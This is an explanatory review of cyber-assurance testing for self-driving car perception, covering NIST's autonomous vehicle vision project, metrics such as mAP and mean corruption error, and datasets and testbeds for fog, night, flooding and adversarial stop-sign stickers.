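# Cyber assurance for autonomous vehicles: public datasets and testbeds for difficult and adversarial road conditions

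## What cyber assurance means for a self-driving car

Cyber assurance for autonomous vehicles is the work of showing, with evidence, that a self-driving car will keep driving safely when its surroundings are hard to perceive or someone has tampered with them. It overlaps with both road safety and computer security. Much of it depends on public datasets and testbeds, because outsiders rarely get access to a commercial car's software or data. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, runs a project on the subject. The system being tested is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver in the conditions for which the system was designed.

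A driverless car approaching a stop sign can brake late, or enter the junction without braking, if it has trouble recognising the sign. Fog may blur the sign until the car is close, or an ambulance parked at the kerb may cover half of it. Someone may also have stuck on a printed pattern that a computer has optimised so that recognition software no longer reports a stop sign. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres every second, so even a one-second delay in recognising the sign leaves it much less room to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of versions of all three changes in a simulator at NIST.

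### From the camera to the brakes

A self-driving car turns sensor data into driving actions in several steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene many times a second. Perception software uses these recordings to list the objects around the car, with the type and position of each, such as a stop sign 40 metres ahead on the right. Motion forecasting predicts where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. A planner uses the list and the forecasts to choose a path and a speed, and control software operates the brakes and steering. *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles* (Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues, 2024) summarises these steps as "sense-think-act". Some newer systems train a single network to perform several of the steps, which makes it harder to inspect what passes between them.

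An error can enter at any stage of the chain. Fog reduces the contrast of the sensor's image, and later software can only partly restore it. The sticker leaves the image sharp but causes an error in perception, where the recognition model gives the sign the wrong label or none. An error in position tends to cause harm at later stages. If perception judges a car in the next lane to be half a metre closer than it is, the forecast may wrongly show it cutting in, and the planner then brakes unnecessarily. The timing of an error also matters. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the decision software may abandon a stop if confidence in the sign drops after the car has begun to brake. The planner can also make mistakes even when its list of objects is correct.

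A perception error also need not cause a crash. The car may carry a detailed map that already includes the stop sign, or its camera may detect the sign a few metres later, with enough distance left to stop. The map doesn't help with a temporary sign at roadworks or the fold-out sign on a school bus. Vassilev and colleagues give this as one reason for testing stop signs.

### Difficult and adversarial conditions

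The fog and the ambulance are difficult conditions, a term that covers weather, light, road state and obstructions that make perception harder without anyone intending it. The ambulance is also an occlusion, an object that blocks the sensor's view of part or all of another object. The sticker is an adversarial condition, a change someone made to the scene to cause an error.

The difference between natural and adversarial conditions matters when estimating risk. An operator can use climate records to find how many hours of fog a city gets in a year and combine that with how often the car fails in fog. Adversarial stickers have no comparable base rate, because an attacker searches for a pattern that works, can test it on a similar model beforehand, and can then print many copies. Average performance over randomly drawn conditions is therefore a poor guide to how the car will perform in a condition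 an attacker chooses.

NIST's own usage blurs the distinction between difficult conditions and attacks. Vassilev and colleagues list as "adversarial parameters" two ambulance positions, a fire engine, a tree, a pole, a pedestrian and two bushes, alongside spray paint and pattern patches on the sign itself. Any score averaged over that list combines the effects of parked vehicles with those of deliberate tampering. NIST staff drew the distinction more clearly three years earlier in their slides for a 2023 workshop, *Robust AI for ADS*, which list separately environmental factors such as light and weather, traffic conditions such as road surface and occlusion, and malicious attacks on signs and road markings.

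Some conditions are hard to classify as difficult or adversarial, whatever terms are used. A teenager who sprays a tag on a stop sign probably isn't trying to make cars misread it, so the paint is closer to dirt than to an attack. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reported on a South Korean team led by Seong Tae Kim and Hong Joo Lee whose attack imitates ordinary wear on traffic signs. Rust is adversarial only if someone put it there to mislead cars, and it could look identical on camera to rust caused by rain, which is merely a difficult condition.

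### Why ordinary vehicle security does not cover the sticker

Vehicle cybersecurity usually means protecting networks and software. It checks that messages inside the car come from the right component and that updates carry a valid signature, and it keeps attackers from reaching the brakes over the mobile connection. The security panel at NIST's March 2022 industry workshop mostly discussed this kind of protection. *Workshop Report* (Schlenoff, Lightman and colleagues, 2022) records concerns about fraudulent signals, denial-of-service attacks that disable components, and the supply chain. The panelists chose availability, meaning that the vehicle works when the driver needs it, as the principle to focus on.

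The sticker gets past those defences because it makes the recognition model, running as its makers trained it, assign the wrong label to an accurate image of the street. The camera works, every message on the internal network is authentic, and the software is exactly what the manufacturer shipped. Nobody has broken into anything, so an intrusion detector would find nothing.

Security researchers call this a physically realizable attack. The attacker uses a sticker, a printed sign or a beam of light to change what the sensors record, and needs no access to the car's software. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as summarised by Schlenoff and colleagues, classifies this as evasion, in which the attacker manipulates the input to a model in use. Poisoning instead corrupts the training data, and privacy attacks try to reverse-engineer the model. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust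 Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, group attacks by whether they enter through the data, the model or the input. In one input attack they survey, researchers held up a circular mirror so that a patch of sunlight fell on a 30 km/h sign. The classifier then labelled the sign 80 km/h, and the attack left no trace once the researchers took the mirror away.

Ordinary security still matters, because a thief who copies the recognition model off a company's servers can design much better stickers. But a car could satisfy every requirement for secure networks and signed updates and still drive through the doctored stop sign. Attendees at the 2022 workshop mentioned this gap only in passing, when they listed physical threats to street signs among the risks that arise after a vehicle leaves the factory.

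### Kinds of test

In this field, a dataset is a fixed collection of recordings, usually labeled with what each one contains. A testbed is a simulator, laboratory, track or instrumented vehicle that lets testers set and repeat test conditions.

Datasets suit open-loop tests, in which the software processes recordings and the tester scores its outputs, but those outputs do not affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what happens next. If it brakes late, for example, it reaches the next sign sooner. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) uses both kinds of test to study an attack on cars that share sensor data with one another. The first part replays logged drives, which could reveal the false positions but not a resulting collision, because the victim never reacts. The second part runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, where the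 victim perceives, plans and acts in every frame while a cooperating car sends it falsified data. One version of the attack shifts a neighbouring car into the victim's lane to make the victim brake on a clear road. The other shifts a stopped car out of the lane to suppress braking and cause a collision.

Open-loop tests are inexpensive, and any laboratory can repeat them on the same images. Closed-loop tests mostly take place in simulators, so their results depend on how accurately the simulator models fog, paint and tyres. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and in the matching real scene.

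Testers can count errors at model level, in the output of one recognition model, or at system level, in the behaviour of the complete vehicle. NIST has used "system-level" in the opposite sense. Schlenoff and colleagues use it for testing components in isolation, and use "full-system" for testing a vehicle among other traffic. NIST's *Progress on Systems Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, a set of slides from the same programme, avoids this confusion by dividing testbeds into those for individual systems and those for the full vehicle.

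Any result should also be interpreted against the system's operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light and speeds in which its makers intend it to drive. A poor score in heavy fog matters little for a fleet that doesn't drive in heavy fog, provided the cars can detect it. Limiting the ODD protects much less against attacks. An operator can keep cars parked when it snows, but excluding stickers from the ODD would not stop an attacker from placing them.

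### The scores, on ten images

Most published results come as one of four numbers. Suppose a tester shows a recognition model ten photographs, six of which contain one stop sign each. The model draws a box around anything it labels a stop sign and gives each box a detection confidence between 0 and 1. The tester discards boxes with a confidence below a threshold of 0.5. A remaining box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true outline is at least half the total area the two cover.

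| Image | Content | Confidence in "stop sign" | Result at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop sign | 0.95 | Correct |
| 2 | Stop sign | 0.90 | Correct |
| 3 | Stop sign | 0.80 | Correct |
| 4 | Stop sign | 0.60 | Correct |
| 5 | Stop sign in fog | 0.30 | Missed |
| 6 | Stop sign behind ambulance | No box | Missed |
| 7 | Red shop sign | 0.70 | False alarm |
| 8 | Red umbrella | 0.40 | Discarded, rightly |
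| 9 and 10 | Empty road | No box | Nothing to find |

Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, here four out of five, or 80%. Recall is the share of real signs that the model reports, here four out of six, or 67%. Changing the threshold raises one and lowers the other. At a threshold of 0.25, the model finds the sign in the fog but also reports the umbrella, so recall rises to 83% and precision falls to 71%. At 0.75, precision rises to 100%, but the model misses half the signs. Low precision makes the car brake for objects such as umbrellas, while low recall makes it run stop signs.

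Average precision doesn't depend on a single confidence threshold. It is calculated by ranking the boxes from most to least confident and recording the precision at each correct one. Here the values are 1, 1, 1, then 4/5 because the shop sign ranks above the fourth correct box, then 5/7. The sign that the model never found counts as zero, and the average over the six signs is 0.75. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these scores over all types of object, so if the same model scored 0.65 on pedestrians, its mAP over the two types would be 0.70. Many benchmarks also average over several overlap requirements. mAP is useful for ranking models but is a rather poor measure of danger, since it gives a sign missed at 15 metres the same weight as one missed at 80.

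Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack causes the intended error. If testers put the sticker on the four signs that the model had detected, photograph them again, and find that the model now misses three, the rate is 75%. Counting all six signs would give five out of six, or 83%, but would wrongly include the two that the model had already missed because of the fog and the ambulance. Suppose a complete car then drives up to the four stickered signs. Its camera detects two of the three missed signs at closer range, in time for the car to stop, but the car drives through the third. The system-level rate is 25%. Both rates are correct for the same sticker, so readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing whether it applies to the model or the whole car.

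### The NIST project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds demonstration systems with companies. Its draft portfolio dated 21 January 2026 (NCCoE, 2026) lists 22 active projects, including Autonomous Vehicle Vision. The contact for that project is Apostol Vassilev, the first author of the stop-sign study. The project's page, NCCoE's *Autonomous Vehicle Vision*, defines cyber assurance as "a comprehensive approach to ensure the security, integrity, and availability of systems and data". This is close to the standard definition of information security. Read literally, it doesn't cover the sticker, which doesn't alter the car's systems or data.

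NCCoE's plans are better aimed than the definition. It proposes to measure the outputs of perception and motion forecasting to detect physically realizable attacks and gauge their effect on the vehicle's decisions and safety. It also proposes to use generative AI to look for rare failure modes, which are realistic but uncommon situations that a system handles wrongly. The work should produce a testbed, developed with industry, for discovering weaknesses in the machine learning, and a public dataset of what NCCoE calls "extraordinary events". White papers are to describe both.

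There are several reasons to build such a dataset. NIST noted in its 2023 slides that cameras on ordinary drives collect mostly uneventful footage, while important events, such as a person climbing out of a manhole, are hard to find. Manufacturers treat their recordings as proprietary. According to Schlenoff and colleagues, small firms may lack the capital for a closed track and a sensor-equipped vehicle.

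NCCoE wants the dataset to help designers learn to develop safer vehicles. But once a company has trained its models on the public images, a high score on those images is weak evidence of how the car will handle an event they do not include. A benchmark needs a test set that outsiders cannot see, and NCCoE's description does not mention one.

The project grew out of a broader vehicle programme. NIST's leadership traces the agency's work in the field to at least 2004 and a military research programme on ground robots. The current work began in the 2022 budget year with money from an internal fund for new research, more than 60 interviews with companies and other interested parties, and the two-day workshop of March 2022. Workshop participants disagreed about what NIST could usefully do. Schlenoff and colleagues report that some thought no credible test could quantify safety in any meaningful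 way. The group on artificial intelligence thought NIST was well placed to supply measurements but not to decide what counts as acceptable, which the group expected legislators, insurers and risk assessors to do. NIST is not a regulator and cannot require anyone to pass the tests it designs.

A second year of funding paid for work on sensors, AI, cybersecurity and communications, and for a testbed to study how these interact. The cybersecurity work is the clearest precursor to the present project, because NIST planned a testbed for measuring attacks on machine learning in vehicles and the defences against them. A framework that NIST circulated before its next workshop also listed cyber events and adversarial AI among the disturbances to inject into a test. That workshop, in September 2023, drew over 600 people, more than 40% of them from industry. One of the requests that NIST put on a slide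 was "Do you know that NIST cybersecurity framework? Just do that for autonomous vehicles." Others complained that NIST concentrated on safety and paid too little attention to deliberate abuse of the vehicle. By then the AI team had a computing cluster, open-source models and public datasets, and had ordered a test vehicle. In a February 2024 talk, *Lessons Learned from the NIST Automated Vehicle Program*, Vassilev (2024) said that one goal of the programme was to give government agencies the knowledge to write regulations. Another part of the programme has since continued separately as NIST's *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles*, which grades driving decisions in four tiers.

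The NCCoE project's output has been slow to arrive. The January portfolio listed white papers for release during 2026, but NIST's list of current drafts of 2 March had none on vehicle vision (NIST, 2026). In June the project's status was still "Preparing Draft", and as of early December 2026 neither a white paper nor the dataset appears to have come out. For now, outsiders can examine the stop-sign study, for which Vassilev and colleagues have put their code online.

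## Datasets recorded on real roads in bad conditions

NIST has yet to publish its planned dataset of extraordinary events, so outsiders who want to test perception in real bad weather rely mostly on university recordings. General driving datasets are not much help. BDD100K, a large collection from Berkeley, includes 10,000 images with a label for every pixel. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (*ACDC*, 2021) checked these by hand and found fog, darkness, rain or snow in only 1,346. They deliberately recorded those conditions for their own Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC).

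### Making a recording

*FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) describes a Renault Zoe used to record flooded roads in Australia. The car carries front and rear cameras, a 64-beam lidar on the roof, and a motion sensor with satellite correction that locates the car to within about five centimetres. Each second, the cameras take 30 frames, the lidar completes 10 turns and the motion sensor takes 200 readings, so they rarely record at the same moment. A central computer timestamps each reading, and users have to match the timestamps to combine camera and lidar data. At 60 km/h the car moves 0.8 metres in 50 milliseconds, so a mismatch of that length can put a lidar point from a pedestrian on the wall behind her. At that speed the car also travels 1.7 metres during each lidar turn, which smears the point cloud. Malone and colleagues did not correct the smear, but they supply the speed and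 turning rate needed to do so.

*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) uses recordings from X-CAR, a research vehicle with five cameras that together give a 360-degree view. Their group drove it on campus, highway, residential and rural routes, each in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. With a campus drive in good light, that makes 25 combinations of route and conditions. The cameras took more than 1.2 million frames. The researchers cut the stretches before and after each route and kept two frames a second instead of ten, because neighbouring frames look nearly the same. This left 156,345 images, of which they labelled 750 by hand.

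These datasets are small because labelling takes so long. In ACDC, annotators outlined every object and assigned the pixels to classes such as road, sidewalk or sky, which took about 3.3 hours per image. At that rate, the 4,006 bad-weather images took over 13,000 hours to label, or more than six years of full-time work for one person.

### Labelling what the annotator cannot see

Testers score a model against labels that are assumed to be correct, but in dense fog or on an unlit road the annotator, like the model, may not see an object. Guessing introduces errors into the labels. Leaving the object out is hardly better, because the model is then not penalized for missing it and may be penalized for detecting it.

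ACDC makes images taken in bad conditions easier to label by pairing each one with a clear image from nearly the same spot. The car drives the same route in bad and normal conditions, and the images are matched by GPS position. Annotators first label what they can make out in the bad image alone. They then use the clear image to label more of the bad one, such as an unclear patch that turns out to be road. The dataset includes the full labels and a mask of the regions that were unclear in the bad image.

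Sakaridis and colleagues used the mask to check whether a network's confidence drops where people also had trouble. They asked for a confidence value at every pixel and gave credit for low values inside the mask. Using a network's ordinary output probabilities as confidence values usually scored worse than declaring 100% confidence everywhere. Perfect knowledge of the mask would have raised the night score of one network, DeepLabv3+, from 59.2% to 67.1%. These results weigh against having a car slow down whenever its perception becomes unsure, at least if it relies on the raw scores from these 2021 networks.

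X-CAR used a simpler rule, labelling every object that an annotator could identify and whose box was larger than 20 by 20 pixels. In fog, this rule probably excludes distant cars from the ground truth, although they are the hardest to detect.

To mark flood water, the FRED team labelled the front camera's pixels as road, water hazard or other, using software that carries labels from one frame to the next, and then checked the results by hand. They could not label the lidar data the same way because lidar beams often fail to return from water. Users can project the points that do return onto the labelled image and copy the labels across, but most of the water surface has no points.

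### The same street in clear and bad weather

Recording the same place in clear and in bad weather helps with interpreting scores as well as with labelling. If a model does worse on foggy images from one city than on clear images from another, the cause may be the fog, the streets or the camera. Two recordings of one place keep the road, buildings and signs the same. The match is never exact, because, as Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiDSeg*, nobody can record the same moving traffic at the same moment in both kinds of weather. Parked cars also change between recordings, and trees lose their leaves.

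Some researchers recreate bad weather indoors. Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets* lists 12,000 samples from real driving and another 1,500 from a fog chamber with controlled conditions. Other datasets, such as Occluded nuScenes and DRIVE-C, use clear images degraded by computer.

ACDC has paired images, but its best-known drops in score come from comparing it with Cityscapes, a dataset of streets in Germany and neighbouring countries in good weather. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the same ratio of shared to total area that testers use for boxes, here computed on the pixels of each class and averaged over the 19 classes. Sakaridis and colleagues started from a network called DeepLabv2, which scored 65.1% on Cityscapes and 38.0% on ACDC. HRNet, a stronger network, scores 80.4% on Cityscapes but only 35.3% on ACDC if trained only on Cityscapes.

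After training on ACDC's labels, HRNet reached 75.0% on ACDC. The images therefore still contained most of the information it needed, but it had not learned to use that information from clear-weather training. Training on ACDC also adapted the network to the local streets and camera, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the 45-point gap was due to weather. Training on both datasets together gave 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so learning to handle bad weather did not reduce performance in good weather.

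| Network and training (mIoU on ACDC, %) | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, clear weather only (2021) | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet, ACDC labels (2021) | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| LiDSeg, ACDC labels (2026) | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 75.1 |

Night is the hardest condition in every row. LiDSeg is a compact network for in-car computers with about 60% of HRNet's parameters, so matching HRNet's score is an achievement. But its night score is no better than HRNet's was five years earlier. Much larger networks have reached 78.4% overall. Leta and colleagues suggest that night is harder because darkness brings sensor noise and patchy artificial light, while fog, rain and snow mostly alter an image's channels together, which their method can correct.

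Methods that don't use ACDC's labels have improved far more. In 2021, the best technique for adapting a clear-weather network with unlabelled ACDC images did worse than a network trained on just 100 labelled ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, report 75.7% without the labels, slightly above HRNet's score with all of them, although they start from a much stronger pretrained network. Labelling takes three hours an image, so adapting to a new kind of weather without labels saves a lot of time, though testers still need labelled images to check whether the adaptation worked.

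Average scores don't show how each condition affects different classes. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ separately for each condition and found that scores for road and sidewalk were lowest in snow, which makes the two look alike. Scores for people, riders and bicycles were lowest in fog. Traffic signs scored 54.4% at night and 75.9% in rain. Li and colleagues describe a similar confusion between wet sidewalks and roads. These surfaces have no distinctive shape, so a model has to rely on texture, which snow and water cover.

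### One route through the seasons

Other teams have driven one route many times. Boreas and the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC) are among the snow and all-season recordings that Malone and colleagues list as having a full set of driving sensors. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need for Object Detection*, describe three more:

| Dataset | Recording | Sensors | Labels and limits |
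|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaca365 | A 15 km route in New York over one year | Six cameras, lidar | 7,000 frames with objects and road surface; no radar |
| MSU-4S | Around a Michigan campus, including heavy rain and snow | Three cameras, two lidars, six radars | Over 100,000 frames with boxes, some sequences only partly labelled |
| Oxford RobotCar | More than 100 drives of a 10 km route | Six cameras, lidar | Over 20 million frames; no class labels |

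Ithaca365's labels include the hidden parts of partly covered objects, which makes the dataset useful for studying occlusion. Researchers can use RobotCar to test whether a car recognises where it is, but not whether it recognises objects such as cyclists, because the dataset has no class labels.

With a hundred passes, a tester can also compare one snowy day with another and measure how much scores vary when the weather stays the same. Without that measurement, a drop in score between one clear drive and one snowy drive means little.

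### Flooded roads

FRED contains about 5,340 samples from five places around Brisbane, most of them recorded after a major flood in early 2025. A person drove the Zoe as close to the water as was safe. For comparison, the team also has recordings of drives at four of the five places in dry conditions.

Earlier water datasets contain only photographs and are now hard to obtain. Puddle-1000, the field's usual benchmark, went offline when its storage service closed, and Night-Puddle can be downloaded only through a service that requires a Chinese phone number. Outsiders can no longer easily check published scores on either dataset.

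Malone and colleagues used the flooded drive at Mount Cotton to train a network with an extra module for reflections. It scored 86.9% on those training images and between 6.9% and 31.1% at the other four sites. They also tested four models that other groups had built for off-road terrain, urban floods or water surfaces. Most of these scores were 25% or lower, and the best was 43.4% at Dairy Creek, where two of the other models scored zero. These figures are somewhat inflated because a frame counts as perfect when it contains no water and the model predicts none.

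The reflection network detected water fairly well at close range but missed most of it at moderate distance, where a car would still have room to stop. Robotaxis have driven into floodwater. The models also falsely detected water in shadows and patchy road surfaces, which would make a moving car brake unnecessarily.

FRED's cleanest comparison of dry and flooded roads is in place recognition, where a car locates itself by finding the most similar stored image. Eight methods searched images of dry roads, and a match within 10 metres counted as correct. All eight scored 100% on dry test drives. On flooded roads, average scores fell by 5 to 8 percentage points for seven methods and by 18 for the eighth. At Pullenvale, where only a stream crossed the road, scores barely fell.

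The dry baseline is easy because the test and reference drives took place within ten minutes of each other. It is also unclear how much besides the water had changed by the time of the dry drives. Malone and colleagues write that months passed, but the dates in the file names for the flooded and dry drives at Cambogan are one day apart.

### Fog that seems to help

Gohari and colleagues tested three object detectors on the 750 hand-labelled X-CAR images, which contain 3,169 objects in eight classes such as car, person and stop sign. YOLOv8 is fast enough to run in a car, Co-DETR is larger and slower, and SAM3 is a large general model that looks for whatever a text prompt names. Over the 24 difficult combinations, they averaged 34.2%, 53.2% and 56.1% respectively on a strict version of mAP. All three scored lowest on the unlit highway, from 12.9% to 26.8%.

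Only the campus route has a drive in good light, so it is the only one on which anybody can calculate a drop.

| Campus condition (mAP, %) | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient light | 41.7 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| Low light | 32.6 | 54.1 | 46.1 |
| No light | 37.2 | 38.6 | 51.7 |
| Direct sunlight | 29.7 | 48.4 | 53.5 |
| Fog | 36.7 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Rain | 38.8 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| Snow | 30.9 | 52.1 | 55.6 |

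YOLOv8 does worse in every bad condition, as expected, but Co-DETR scores 8 points higher in fog than in good light, and SAM3 scores 19 points higher. Fog doesn't improve a camera's view, so the higher scores probably have other causes. Each row is based on only 30 images, so a few easy scenes can change a score substantially, and the cars may have been nearer on the foggy drive. The labelling rule also tends to raise scores in fog, because the annotator left out distant cars they couldn't identify. The benchmark is more useful for ranking the three detectors on the same images than for measuring how much fog reduces their performance.

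The researchers also had SAM3 label the remaining images automatically and retrained YOLOv8 on them, which raised its average from 34.2% to 50.2%. They kept the 750 test images out of the training, but the training images came from the same drives and could include frames from half a second before or after a test frame. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on the same streets on the same days.

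### Rare events

Snow returns every winter, but a team that wants examples of a rarer hazard, such as a sofa in the fast lane, has to stage it or search a great deal of footage. Either way, the team first needs to define what it is looking for. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio et al., 2025) reviewed 78 datasets and found that researchers use the word "anomaly" for quite different things. It can mean a familiar object in the wrong place, such as a fallen tree, an object from a class the model has probably never learned, such as a lion in the driving lane, or an ordinary object moving in an unusual way, such as a car cutting across four lanes.

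What a score measures depends on how the dataset defines "unusual". The test images in LostAndFound, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, include nine objects that do not appear in its training images. These objects are new to the model but not necessarily rare on the road. Fleet operators have far more footage to choose from than universities do. In 2025, Waymo released a set of rare, "long-tail" scenes for testing models that plan a path directly from camera images. Searches through driving logs tend to find events that a person or system noticed, such as hard braking. They can easily miss an obstacle that the software failed to detect and the car happened to pass safely. Because people chose the scenes for being unusual, the share that a model gets wrong doesn't give its failure rate in ordinary driving.

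### Which conditions are missing

Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues include a table of 36 driving datasets that marks the bad conditions each one contains. Five of the 36 are simulated, and removing them makes the gaps wider:

| Condition | All 36 datasets | The 31 real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 33 | 30 |
| Rain | 32 | 28 |
| Snow | 6 | 5 |
| Fog | 6 | 2 |
| Wet-road reflections | 5 | 2 |
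| Glare | 3 | 2 |

The table omits ACDC, CADC and Boreas, and it predates FRED. Its counts for night and rain are inflated because several entries, such as NuScenes-QA, add questions and answers to images from nuScenes, which has its own row. A tick also doesn't show how much data a dataset has for that condition. Only two real recordings have a tick for fog. One is BDD100K, in which Sakaridis and colleagues found few bad-weather images. The other is V2X-Radar, which the survey's text describes as covering sun, rain, dusk and night, with no mention of fog.

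Glare is probably the most worrying gap, since low sun occurs daily in most cities. On the X-CAR campus route, direct sunlight reduced YOLOv8's performance more than snow did. The table has no column for combinations of conditions, but they also matter. *Towards safer roads*, a benchmark with eight single weather effects and four mixtures, found that haze with rain caused frequent detection failures.

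### Beyond the reach of a recording

More driving would fill some of these gaps, but several limits would remain. One is the difficulty of identifying causes. When it rains, drops land on the lens, the road becomes reflective, the sky darkens, drivers switch on their headlights and pedestrians put up umbrellas. A matched pair of drives can show that a detector did worse on the wet day, but not which of these changes was responsible. Gohari and colleagues attribute the poor scores on the unlit highway to motion blur and darkness together, which is plausible, but their recordings contain no fast drive in good light that would separate the two.

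Some situations are also too dangerous to record on real roads, such as driving into a crowd in fog. The FRED driver stopped short of water that looked unsafe, so the dataset has no footage of a fast approach to a deep flood.

Recordings also allow only open-loop tests. If a model detects the water at Cambogan two seconds late, a tester can count the missed frames but can't see where the car would have ended up.

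Deliberate attacks are almost absent from these datasets. The survey's table has no column for them, and waiting to record real ones, such as altered stop signs, would be slow. A team could stage attacks and film them, but the footage would contain only patterns that someone had already designed, and an attacker could make a new one.

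## Datasets made by degrading or generating images

Recorded drives rarely isolate a single effect of bad weather, so researchers add one to a clear recording by computer. The cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so the original labels remain correct, and the researchers know exactly how strong the effect is. If a detector scores 60% on clean images and 45% on blurred copies of them, the blur caused the loss. The method's weakness is that the simulated effect may not closely resemble the real one.

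### Mean corruption error

Most of these benchmarks follow a design that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to a standard set of photographs at five severities each. For each corruption, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for an older network, AlexNet. The division puts easy and hard corruptions on one scale. The result is the corruption error (CE). If E(c,s) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and B(c,s) is the baseline's, then:

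CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] ÷ [B(c,1) + … + B(c,5)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over all corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so it measures only the error the corruption adds. The example below uses invented error rates for two corruptions at three severities.

| Error rate (%) | Clean | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Blur 1 | Blur 2 | Blur 3 |
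|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 35 | 53 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Model B | 30 | 35 | 40 | 51 | 35 | 50 | 65 |

Model A's error rates in fog add up to 108, against 180 for the baseline, so its CE for fog is 60%. Its error rates for blur add up to 130, against 200 for the baseline, so its CE for blur is 65%. The average of the two gives an mCE of 62.5%, which means that Model A makes about 62.5% as many errors as the baseline, not that it is wrong 62.5% of the time. Model B's mCE is 72.5%.

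The order reverses on the relative measure, with 127.5% for A and 67.5% for B. Model B loses less accuracy to fog and blur, but it makes three times as many errors on clean images. A car on a foggy road needs few errors in total, so mCE is the better guide there. The relative measure helps show whether newer networks handle corruption better or are just better at recognising objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich found mostly the latter. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, but relative robustness had barely changed since AlexNet. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested 30 driving models and reports that those with higher clean scores also tended to score higher on corrupted images, although some with similar clean scores differed in how much their scores fell. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) extends the approach to models that plan a path, and scores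 them by path error and collision rate.

The mean gives every corruption the same weight, so JPEG compression counts as much as fog, regardless of how often a car encounters each. It is also a weak measure of robustness to deliberate attacks, because nobody tuned the corruptions to the model.

Severity levels rarely correspond to anything measurable on a road. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, set theirs by eye, strengthening each effect until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the level just below that as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. All 32 effects they tested on two driver-assistance systems caused failures, which is unsurprising because the maximum levels were close to the limit of what a person could make out.

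### Fog by formula

A common way to add fog is the Koschmieder model, which mixes each pixel's colour with the colour of the fog:

new pixel = t × old pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and β is the density of the fog. With β at 0.03 per metre, a car 20 metres away keeps 55% of its original signal, and at 100 metres it keeps only 5%. Sakaridis and colleagues, who later recorded ACDC, used this model to add fog to the clear streets of Cityscapes. These synthetic images are useful because real foggy images are scarce. Foggy Driving, a real test set, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

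The formula needs a distance for every pixel, but many benchmarks add fog without using distances. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) laid a cloudy pattern over the whole image, so a car at 10 metres can get as much fog as one at 100 metres. They simulated glare by adding a bright spot at a random point, which may be on the road surface. They tested five models that answer questions about driving images.

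Glare, which real recordings seldom include, reduced the performance of several of the models more than any other condition in their tests. On questions about the objects in a scene, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 42.1% to 40.6% in fog and to 29.5% in glare. Glare also increased the model's overconfidence, widening the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 49.5 to 63.4 points. On questions from French driving-theory tests, its accuracy barely changed in any condition. Models can probably answer many of these questions from general knowledge of driving, which makes the questions a poor test of vision.

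### Occluded nuScenes

Weather also affects lidar and radar, which most corruption benchmarks leave out. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) cover all three sensors in *Occluded nuScenes*. They started from nuScenes, a set of drives in Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, and wrote ten kinds of degradation for it:

| Sensor | Degradation | What the software does | Settings |
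|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt | Adds patches, stronger where the image is bright | Opacity 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Camera | Water | Smears the image and overlays droplets | Opacity 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Camera | Scratches | Overlays pictures of scratches | Depends on the picture |
| Camera | Soiling | Blurs areas shaped like dirt from real lenses | Blur filter 15 to 251 pixels wide |
| Radar | Failed unit | Removes one of the five radars | Chosen at random |
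| Radar | Lost points | Deletes points at random | 0–99% |
| Radar | Noise | Shifts each point by a random amount | Standard deviation 0.1–2 m |
| Lidar | Blind side | Deletes all points on one side of the car | Front, back, left or right |
| Lidar | Blind angle | Deletes a wedge of points | For example 30°, 60° or 90° |
| Lidar | Lost points | Deletes points at random | 0–99% |

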